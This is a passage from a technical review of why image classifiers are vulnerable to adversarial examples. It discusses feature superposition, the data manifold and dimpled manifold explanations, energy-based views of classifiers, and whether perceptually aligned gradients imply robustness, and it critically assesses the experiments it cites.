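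By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while making a network more robust. Bereska and colleagues found that it increased superposition when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, and reduced it when the task was complex or capacity was limited. Their tests included simple fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The complexity of the task could also explain the ImageNet result, since 1,000 classes are demanding for a ResNet-18. But the increases contradict the idea that adversarial training works simply by reducing superposition.

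$F$ is also an indirect measure, because it depends on how evenly a network uses its features and has no term for the angles between them. Two features used equally often give $F = 2$ whether they are perpendicular or nearly parallel, even though the angle determines how much they interfere.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active in ResNet-18 on 100,000 images, before and after an attack. The table compares the one-step fast gradient sign method with PGD.

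| Part of the network | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 (last) | 126 | 128 | 351 |

One would expect the jump from 126 to 351 if PGD worked by activating many overlapping features. But an autoencoder trained on natural images may need many entries to describe any unusual activation. Testing random perturbations that produce equally unusual activations would help distinguish these explanations. The one-step attack barely changed the count in the last stage, so if it also fooled the network on many images, errors do not require the extra features.

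Gorton and Lewis give the last stage 2,048 dimensions, but Stevinson and colleagues give 512 for ResNet-18 and 2,048 for the larger ResNet-50. The dictionary was eight times the width of the layer, so this discrepancy leaves its size uncertain.

Stevinson and colleagues checked how faithfully autoencoders reproduce attacked activations in a CLIP model. They took images that the model classified correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it, then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In three earlier layers, this changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. In a late layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 86% on the unaltered images and rose from 0% to 11% on the attacked ones. Autoencoders capture most of what an attack does, but they may be least reliable in late layers, where Gorton and Lewis saw the largest effect.

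### Deriving the best attack from the overlaps

The toy networks so far reconstruct their inputs and have no classes. Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which one can calculate both the overlaps and the correct answer after any perturbation. Each input contains several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input to $h = W_e x$, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, then scores each class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$.

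Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from class $j$ to class $k$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference between the two scores by

$$(w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e\, \delta.$$

For a fixed l2 length, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the direction

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

The attack therefore changes each input number in proportion to how well its direction in the compressed layer lines up with $w_k - w_j$. Under superposition, the inputs it changes include evidence for classes unrelated to $j$ or $k$.

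Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions. Both use $(1, 0)$ for class 1 and $(0, 1)$ for class 2. For class 3, the first uses $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second uses $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Each network takes one input number per class and uses the same directions for reading and writing. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 is then proportional to $(-1, 1, 0)$ in the first network and $(-1, 1, -\sqrt{2})$ in the second. The second attack changes the class 3 input the most, and it shifts the scores about 41% further for the same l2 budget. The networks have the same number of classes and dimensions, so the difference comes entirely from how they arrange the directions.

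PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random directions. This high similarity is not very surprising, because the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two scores and so holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. The result confirms that PGD follows this gradient. The link to superposition comes from what the gradient contains.

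Other experiments test that link more directly. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class a perpendicular direction. None of the 1,000 attacks tried at each budget then changed the prediction without also changing the correct answer. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to the others during training, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

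When the layer stayed at two dimensions and the number of classes rose from two to eight, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% to 11.1%. However, adding classes also makes the task harder, and adding dimensions gives the network more capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, raises the capacity objection to the control in which no attacks succeeded, because that control added dimensions to make room for perpendicular directions instead of reducing the overlap in a network of fixed width.

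### Transfer from shared geometry

If two networks arrange their features in the same way, the same perturbation should fool both. Stevinson and colleagues proved this for networks whose directions differ only by a rotation or reflection $Q$. The second network's best attack is then

$$(QW_e)^\top (Qw_k - Qw_j) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j),$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. The attack depends on the angles between features, which a rotation does not change.

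Correlations in the data influence these angles, since a network benefits from separating features that often occur together. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights under three conditions. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, each class had a partner whose inputs were active at the same time. In the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together.

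The networks had more similar overlaps when the correlations were stronger. With six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between two networks' sets of overlaps averaged 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92 in the three conditions, and attacks transferred 5%, 33% and 98% of the time.

This result makes it harder to use transfer to tell bugs from features of the data. With independent inputs, an attack exploits an arrangement specific to one network and, like Nakkiran's adversarial bugs, rarely transfers, whereas almost every attack in the ring transfers. Under Crawford and colleagues' score, most attacks with independent inputs would probably count as bugs and most attacks in the ring as features, although both kinds exploit overlapping directions. The two explanations are also hard to separate in the ring because the activity of neighbouring classes may carry some information about the label.

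### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together, and inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. A narrower bottleneck forces the class directions $w_c$ to overlap more.

For each successful attack from class $j$ to class $k$, they calculated two lists with one entry per class. The first measures how far the perturbation $\delta$ pushes the image towards class $c$, using the input gradient of that class's score, $\nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta$. The second is the effect predicted from the overlaps alone, $w_c \cdot (w_k - w_j)$. They correlated the two lists, leaving out $j$ and $k$ because the attack changes those scores by design. For instance, one attack that changed the prediction from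 "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for l-infinity attacks of 2/255. The last column uses artificially corrupted images.

| Bottleneck width | Correlation of the two lists | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
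| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation rises steeply as the bottleneck narrows. In a ResNet-50, it rose from 0.33 to 0.80 while accuracy stayed above 94%, so lower accuracy does not explain the rise. In the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.34 to 0.61.

Part of this agreement follows from how a network computes its scores. Each score is $w_c \cdot h$ plus a constant, so any movement of $h$ changes each score by an amount that depends on $w_c$. If an attack moves $h$ roughly along $w_k - w_j$, the two lists must be similar. With a bottleneck of width 2, all ten scores depend on two numbers, so the lists can't differ much. The changes to "horse" and "ship" may be side effects of the attack rather than the reason it succeeds.

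Accuracy under attack is more direct evidence of whether overlap makes the network vulnerable, and it hardly changes with the width of the bottleneck. About 20% of correct classifications survived the attack at width 2 and 15% at width 10, whereas the network should be much easier to attack at width 2 if overlap between class directions were the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to show that the vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images did fall as the bottleneck narrowed. The figures also suggest that overlap in the final layer shapes the attacks but does not determine how often they succeed. However, accuracy under attack was low at every width, so a weaker attack might reveal a difference. Overlaps in earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not control, could also matter more.

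Superposition can arise without a deliberate bottleneck. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, makes activations vary along fewer dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues raised this penalty twentyfold in vision transformers without a bottleneck, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore increase vulnerability, but this experiment measured the pattern of the attacks, not their success rate.

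Vision transformers trained separately on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes in similar ways, such as placing "cat" close to "dog". But transformers first pre-trained on millions of ImageNet pictures spaced the classes almost equally, in an order that varied randomly between networks. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to accuracy near 100%, which leaves no confusion between similar classes to shape the arrangement. If attacks transfer because networks share a geometry, those that exploit overlaps between classes in the final layer should transfer less well between the pre-trained networks.

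Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They expect it to be the main cause when network capacity is tight and a secondary one otherwise. They leave the question of how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features to later work.

### Does adversarial training drop non-robust features?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon the patterns in the data that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. With fewer features to store, the network would need less superposition.

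Elimadi used the toy network of Gorton and Lewis, again with 100 features and 20 dimensions, at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90. He labelled 30 randomly chosen features robust and multiplied their values by 6.0, then labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

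The chosen values largely explain the exact match. Elimadi set the attack budget at 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for these data. A non-robust feature is never larger than 0.2, so the budget is several times what an attacker needs to create or erase one. An active robust feature has a value of at least 4.7, so the whole budget can change it by less than a third. The 70 non-robust features together account for only about 0.26% of the average squared input, so the network loses very little by dropping them.

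The standard network kept the same features when nobody attacked it, so small size alone did not cause the drop. The experiment therefore confirms that adversarial training removes features much smaller than the perturbation budget, roughly as it did in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues. It does not show at what size the network would start to drop features if they varied gradually in size. Elimadi acknowledges that the results can be sensitive to the ratio of the two amplitudes.

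The label "non-robust" is also only an analogy here. Ilyas and colleagues use it only for features that help predict a class, but this network just reconstructs its input and has no classes to predict.

Elimadi also claims that the dropped features interfered more with other features than the retained ones did, but the formula in the paper cannot support this. It calculates interference from $WW^\top$, which has one row for each of the 20 hidden units, and then averages the rows over dropped and retained features, of which there are 100. The overlaps between features are in $W^\top W$. The error may be only in the written formula, but using the right matrix would leave another problem. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped when the length of its direction is below 0.01, but normalises the directions before comparing them. This gives full weight to directions that the network has almost erased,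 so a large overlap with one of them is weak evidence of interference in the trained network. The count of dropped features does not depend on this calculation.

### Fragile patterns or fragile representations?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how a network represents the data. They therefore disagree about whether representing the same patterns better would be enough to make a classifier robust.

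The permuted-label experiment is hard to explain by interference alone. If an attack only activated unrelated features that happen to overlap with "frog" in one network, a new network would learn nothing from them about real frogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attack combines interfering features that are themselves useful. A more specific explanation comes from the formula for the best attack, which changes the evidence for the target class as well as for overlapping classes. A new network could learn from the first change but not from the second. This would be easy to test on Stevinson and colleagues' task by relabeling attacked inputs and measuring what a new network learns from each change.

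Superposition could also explain two other observations. Mądry and colleagues found that robust training needs larger networks, as one would expect if robustness requires storing features less compactly. Robust networks may also lose accuracy on unaltered images because a network of fixed size can represent fewer features when it reduces their overlap. But both observations also fit Nakkiran's argument that robustness requires a more complex classifier.

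If narrow layers force more features to overlap, a deep, narrow network should also be easier to attack than a shallow, wide one with the same accuracy and number of parameters. Hanxun Huang and colleagues found roughly the opposite in adversarially trained networks. This counts against the superposition account only if each narrow layer has to store as many features as each wide one. A deep network might spread its features over more layers, so that no layer is especially crowded. But every layer has to pass on whatever the final decision needs, and a narrow layer has fewer neurons to do it with. Settling this would require measuring overlap and robustness in the same networks.

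A more informative experiment would reduce the overlap between features in a network without changing its width, then test whether the network became more robust at the same accuracy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists this as an open question. On real images, the test would also have to confirm that the perturbations don't change the correct label, which is guaranteed by calculation in the artificial task.

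## Why robust gradients look like images: the data manifold explanation

The data manifold explanation addresses why a robust network's gradients look like parts of dogs or trucks. Less superposition might make the gradients cleaner, but it would not by itself create this resemblance. If a gradient points along the region of natural images, moving along it changes one natural-looking image into another.

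### Smoothed classifiers

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for recognisable gradients in classifiers that owe their robustness to a different method, randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs a network $f$ on each copy, and averages the class probabilities:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x + u)\right].$$

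In another version, each noisy copy casts one vote for its most probable class. Smoothing comes with a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If the two highest averaged probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, no perturbation with an l2 length below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can change the prediction. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, this radius is 0.64. In practice one can only estimate the average from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

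Kaur and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with noisy images rather than adversarial examples, and smoothed it by averaging its scores over noise. They used PGD within an l2 distance of 40 to raise the average score of a target class, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. The images took on visible features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, whereas with a standard network they only became grainy. Starting from the random seeds of Santurkar and colleagues, PGD on the smoothed network produced recognisable objects that often lacked overall coherence, such as several overlapping solar dishes. More noise ($\sigma = 1$) tended to give a single object, while less noise ($\sigma = 0.25$) gave scattered features.

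The network had never trained on an attacked image, so adversarial training is not necessary for recognisable gradients. The comparison was by eye, though, and averaging may account for part of the result. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so patterns that differ from one noisy copy to the next cancel out. Fort and Whitaker got some structure from standard CLIP models in a similar way. But in a smoothed classifier the averaging is part of the model, and it also makes the predictions stable.

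### Directions on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues proposed an explanation that covers both kinds of robust classifier. Near any image, the data manifold is nearly flat, and the tangent space approximates it. Any small change to the image is the sum of an on-manifold part, which lies within the tangent space, and an off-manifold part, which is perpendicular to it. Turning a dog's head slightly is roughly an on-manifold change, while adding static is mostly off-manifold.

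Let $u$ be random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ its off-manifold part. A class output $f$ is off-manifold robust, to degree $\rho$, if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\right]} \le \rho.$$

Its gradient is aligned with the manifold, to the same degree, if

$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho,$$

where $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ is the off-manifold part of the gradient.

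Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two conditions are equivalent for very small Gaussian noise. A small change $u$ alters the output by about $\nabla f \cdot u$. The average square of this alteration is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$ for the whole noise and $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$ for its off-manifold part. Dividing the off-manifold value by the whole cancels $\sigma^2$, so the first ratio becomes the second. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 1 perpendicular to it, both ratios are 0.1.

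The theorem is therefore close to a restatement. The substantial claims, which Srinivas and colleagues offer as hypotheses, are that robust networks are insensitive to changes off the manifold and that people recognise gradients that lie along it.

The first is not obvious, because adversarial training restricts perturbations by their length and treats all directions alike. Their argument is easiest to see for a simpler method that penalises the length of the input gradient:

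$$L + \lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \left(L + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2\right) + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2.$$

A classifier must respond to on-manifold changes to tell classes apart, so the two terms in brackets conflict. Shrinking the last term doesn't interfere with fitting the training images, because they all lie on the manifold. Training should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity first and reduce on-manifold sensitivity only by giving up some accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved this for neural networks.

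### The gradient of an ideal classifier

They also asked what the gradient of the best possible classifier would look like. A Bayes-optimal classifier knows the true distribution of images and gives each class its true probability. When all classes are equally common, its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

Each $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$ is called a score, and it points towards images more typical of class $j$. If every score lies along the manifold, so does this combination of them.

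The same formula removes from the gradient any part of the image unrelated to the label. If every kind of bird appears against the same variety of backgrounds, the scores of all classes have the same component $d$ in the background, and the formula gives $d - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, d = 0$ there, so the gradient covers only the bird. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the image the signal and the rest the distractor, and propose that gradients look meaningful when they lie along the manifold of signals. Some datasets with many varied classes have no distractor, because even the background helps to predict the label.

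These probabilities are undefined away from the manifold, where no images exist, so the argument uses a slightly noisy version of the image distribution. This choice matters for the comparison with non-robust features.

### Three regimes of robustness

To test their hypotheses, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with four methods, each at many strengths: l2 adversarial training, randomised smoothing, the gradient penalty, and a penalty on output changes under noise. They estimated tangent spaces with an autoencoder, which compresses an image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. They then measured how much a network's output changed under random on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same length.

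They also needed an example of a good gradient for comparison. Nobody has a Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so they used scores from diffusion models. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of $x$, the score is approximately $(D(x, \sigma) - x)/\sigma^2$. They compared the score, viewed as an image, with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity based on the activations that two images produce in AlexNet.

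As the strength of robust training increased, the networks passed through three regimes.

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned | Below on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

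The pattern was similar across training methods. On a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, similarity also rose and then fell as the training budget grew. The decline in the last regime supports the explanation, since more robustness would otherwise seem to mean better gradients.

In a further test, each image contained a handwritten digit with an uninformative letter "A" above or below it. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

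Comparing on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal length is a weaker test than the definition, however. There are 128 on-manifold dimensions and 2,944 off-manifold ones, so a random off-manifold perturbation has less of its length along any one direction. If a network is equally sensitive to both kinds, about 96% of its gradient's squared length is still off the manifold. For that squared length to be split evenly, off-manifold noise would have to change the output about 4.8 times less than on-manifold noise. The crossover into the Bayes-aligned regime therefore shows that gradients are turning towards the manifold, but they may still be far from lying along it.

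The reference also depends partly on human judgment, because Srinivas and colleagues chose the noise level of the diffusion scores by how good the scores looked. They did, however, choose it before running the comparison.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites the data manifold explanation as a reason to use robust networks when searching for natural-looking changes to an image that would alter a prediction.

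### Do gradients mark the pixels a classifier uses?

A gradient can resemble an object without marking the pixels that matter most to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this by masking and retraining:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of its gradient there.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top $k$ percent of each image's pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ percent. Set all other pixels to zero.
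3. Train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive difference means pixels with large gradients are more informative than those with small ones. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average. Retraining matters because the original network was not trained on masked images and could fail on them for that reason alone.

For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when $k$ was below 40, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained ResNets gave positive differences, which grew with the training budget. Simpler standard networks gave a positive difference on house numbers but did no better than random on pictures of clothing.

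The shape of a mask can carry information. If a robust gradient traces a dog's outline, the pixels left after masking form the shape of a dog, and a new network could learn to recognise that shape whatever the pixel values were. Shah and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem because they knew in advance where the information was.

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless pattern in every image. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block changed almost no predictions. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

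Shah and colleagues suspected that a standard network's gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, which they called feature leakage. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the standard network's gradients stopped highlighting the bottom block.

They then proved that leakage can occur in a simplified problem. In one example, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the rest are zero. In a very wide network with one hidden layer, a classifier with the largest possible margin can have a gradient that is equally large at the first five positions and zero at the last five. In experiments, standard training gave gradients of this kind, while adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 0.35 left a gradient only at the position that contained the label.

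Simple arithmetic shows why robustness requires this change. A classifier that adds up the five numbers gives a positive example a score of 1, but an attacker can reduce the score to $-0.75$ by lowering each number by 0.35. A network that ignores values smaller than 0.5 responds only to the label, which is still 0.65 after the attack, so its gradient is zero for the other numbers. Thresholds also filter out small values in Allen-Zhu and Li's model.

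Leakage also fits the manifold explanation. No BlockMNIST image has two digits, so changing the meaningless block into a digit would move the image off the manifold.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, used the same geometry to explain why standard networks are fragile. They picture natural images as a sheet floating in a cube, with two classes, such as cats and guacamole, scattered over it. They argue that the decision boundary runs almost parallel to the sheet, rather than cutting it between the classes like a vertical wall.

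Training first pulls the boundary very close to the sheet, because each misclassified image moves it in that direction. Shamir and colleagues call this phase clinging. In a slower phase they call dimpling, training then bends the boundary slightly below the cat images and slightly above the guacamole images. The dimples can be shallow if the network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction, and shallow dimples are easier to fit.

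An attack then only has to move an image a short way up or down. This direction is perpendicular to any path towards real pictures of guacamole, so the perturbation looks like noise.

Adversarial training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary, which increases the distance to the boundary perpendicular to the manifold but hardly changes the distance along it. On CIFAR-10, the average attack on a standard network had an l2 length of 0.305 when restricted to off-manifold directions and 1.87 when restricted to on-manifold ones. If the network's score is roughly linear, the gradient's component in each direction is inversely proportional to the distance, so the gradient is about 9 degrees from perpendicular to the manifold. If deeper dimples raised the off-manifold distance to 1 and the on-manifold distance stayed the same, the angle would grow to about 28 degrees, and the gradient would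 contain more of the changes that people can recognise.

Shamir and colleagues observed decision boundaries clinging to the data and forming dimples in small networks with two or three inputs. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off. However, this distance was already small before training, so the result is limited evidence of clinging.

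They also estimated tangent spaces for real images with autoencoders. On-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 made meaningful changes, such as recolouring a plane and shortening its wings to make it a bird, while off-manifold attacks looked like noise. The table shows the length of ordinary PGD perturbations divided by the length of their on-manifold part, so a higher ratio means an attack more perpendicular to the manifold. The last column shows how much longer an attack had to be when restricted to on-manifold directions.

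| Dataset | Manifold dimensions / pixel values | Ratio for random noise | Ratio for attacks | Extra length on-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

Attacks were mostly perpendicular to the manifold on all three datasets, but so is random noise, because nearly all directions are off-manifold. Attacks were more perpendicular than noise only on CIFAR-10. The last column has the same weakness, because even for a linear classifier with a randomly oriented gradient, on-manifold attacks would have to be 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times longer than unrestricted ones. The measurements confirm that attacks leave the estimated manifold, but give little evidence that training causes them to.

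High dimensionality is itself an old explanation of adversarial examples. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tests it by confining attacks to random subspaces of varying dimension.

The main published objection is to the premise that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) notes that attacks can also succeed on the manifold, and asks how much of the networks' poor performance is due to these on-manifold examples. The dimpled model allows them but places them further from the original image than off-manifold ones. An autoencoder is also only a rough guide to where the manifold is. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average l2 distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, about 26 times the length of an average adversarial perturbation.

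*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures the region of pixel space that a network confidently assigns to one class. On CIFAR-10, this region spans about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class span an estimated 20. The paper argues that networks cannot become robust until their regions have as few dimensions as people's. This can't be meant literally, because a robust classifier must give the same answer after any small change to an image, so its region must contain a small ball around that image, which has all 3,072 dimensions. "Dimension" would have to mean the number of directions in which the region extends far.

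### Classifiers as energy functions

The comparison with diffusion scores has a basis in an idea from Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. An energy-based model gives every input an energy, with low energy meaning high probability. One can treat a classifier's scores $z_c(x)$ this way by setting

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad E(x, y) = -z_y(x), \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c(x)},$$

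where $Z$ is a constant. The gradient of a class score, $\nabla z_y(x)$, is then exactly the score $\nabla \log p(x \mid y)$ in the diffusion sense. Following it should lead to more typical images of the class, provided that the classifier's implied distribution resembles the real one.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to all class scores leaves every predicted probability unchanged, but the implied distribution of images can become anything. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and François Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. It argues that robust classifiers resist such changes because attacks depend on the gradient. That argument applies to the gradient of the loss, but adding $g(x)$ changes neither the loss nor any attack on it,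 so a robust network's class-score gradients can be altered just as arbitrarily. Srinivas and colleagues compared class-score gradients with diffusion scores, so two networks with identical predictions could give different results. The alignment they found must therefore depend on how training shapes the class scores in ways that the predictions don't determine.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, tracked energies during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Attacks found images near the real ones with high energy $E(x, y)$, and each training update lowered that energy. This flattened the energy around real images, and Zhu and colleagues proposed that this is why robust classifiers can generate images.

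Beadini and Masi found in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (2023) that untargeted adversarial examples are very likely under the classifier's implied distribution, which challenges the common assumption that attacks move images off the data manifold. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues found in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (2024) that untargeted attacks even lower an image's energy below that of the original, while targeted attacks raise it.

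This finding is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result because the two concern different energies. Suppose an attack lowers the true class's score from 10 to 8 and raises a wrong class's from 2 to 12. $E(x, y)$ rises from $-10$ to $-8$, but $E(x)$ falls from about $-10$ to $-12$. The finding is also weaker evidence against the manifold explanation than it may seem, because it concerns the likelihood the classifier assigns to an image, and an image can be far from any real photograph and still have low energy.

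More recent work uses energies mainly to improve training. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study overfitting during adversarial training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines adversarial training with joint energy-based models. These models learn both to classify and to generate, and are somewhat robust without being trained on attacks. The combined method searches for high-energy adversarial examples and brings their energy closer to that of the original images.

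### Geometry and non-robust features

Shamir and colleagues call their model complementary to that of Ilyas and colleagues, and associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features. But they offer an alternative explanation of the relabelled images. In their model, an attack pushes every cat down through the boundary, and a new network learns to label these displaced cats guacamole. The new network's boundary stays close to the displaced images and bends back only part of the way, so unaltered cats remain on the correct side. This would happen even if the attack's direction had nothing to do with real cats.

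Nakkiran's perturbations are evidence against this version. They also pushed images across the first network's boundary, but new networks trained on those images did not learn the true classes. Useful patterns in the data explain the difference, while the dimpled model does not. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why attacks transfer between networks, which shared non-robust features would help explain.

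The disagreement with Srinivas and colleagues is narrower. A feature can predict the label only if it varies among natural images, so an exact manifold would have to include the feature's direction. An approximate manifold leaves out directions in which images vary little, and features in such directions were the fragile ones in the Gaussian problem of Ilyas and colleagues. The standard classifier in that problem is Bayes-optimal, yet its gradient, $(1, 20)$, is nearly perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation. An ideal classifier's gradient therefore lies along an approximate manifold only if the classes do not differ in the directions left out.

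Adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to both features changes the ideal classifier. The variances rise from 1 and 0.01 to 1.25 and 0.26, and the optimal weights become $(0.80, 0.77)$, which is almost the same direction as the robust classifier's $(0.69, 0.66)$. In this example, smoothing and adversarial training both produce roughly the best classifier for noisy inputs. The term "Bayes-aligned" describes robust networks well in this sense, but an ideal classifier for clean images may still use non-robust features.

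In Srinivas and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell steeply only when on-manifold sensitivity fell, which suggests that the off-manifold directions added little accuracy. Yet the permuted-label network reached 43.7% accuracy mainly by using faint patterns. Both results can be true if the two kinds of feature are largely redundant. A faint texture could then predict "dog" well on its own but add little for a classifier that already responds to the dog's shape.

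## Does training for aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

Robust training gives a classifier recognisable gradients, probably because it removes sensitivity to changes that lead away from natural images. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether training for recognisable gradients also makes a classifier robust. They trained classifiers to have such gradients without using any attacked images, then measured their robustness.

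The two-feature Gaussian problem gives some reason to think that training for aligned gradients makes a classifier robust. The standard classifier has weights $(1, 20)$ and 32.6% robust accuracy. Forcing its gradient to point from one class mean to the other changes the weights to $(1, 0.2)$ and raises robust accuracy to about 77%, close to the best possible 78.0%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from 98.7% to about 85%. Doubling a linear classifier's weights changes no prediction, so the improvement in robustness comes entirely from the gradient's direction. In a deep network, however, the gradient can change within the perturbation budget, so a good direction at the original image may not be enough.

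### The alignment objective

Ganz and colleagues add a second term to the usual classification loss $L$:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left[1 - \frac{\nabla_x z_c(x) \cdot g(x, c)}{\|\nabla_x z_c(x)\|\,\|g(x, c)\|}\right].$$

$C$ is the number of classes, and $g(x, c)$ is a target direction, meant to show how image $x$ should change to look more like class $c$. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each photograph has ten targets. The bracket equals 0 when the gradient of the class score points along the target and 1 when the two are perpendicular. It does not depend on the gradient's length, and $\lambda$ sets the bracket's weight.

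To check whether training had aligned the gradients, Ganz and colleagues ran targeted PGD with a large perturbation budget and looked at the resulting images. They counted a network as aligned if features of the target class appeared.

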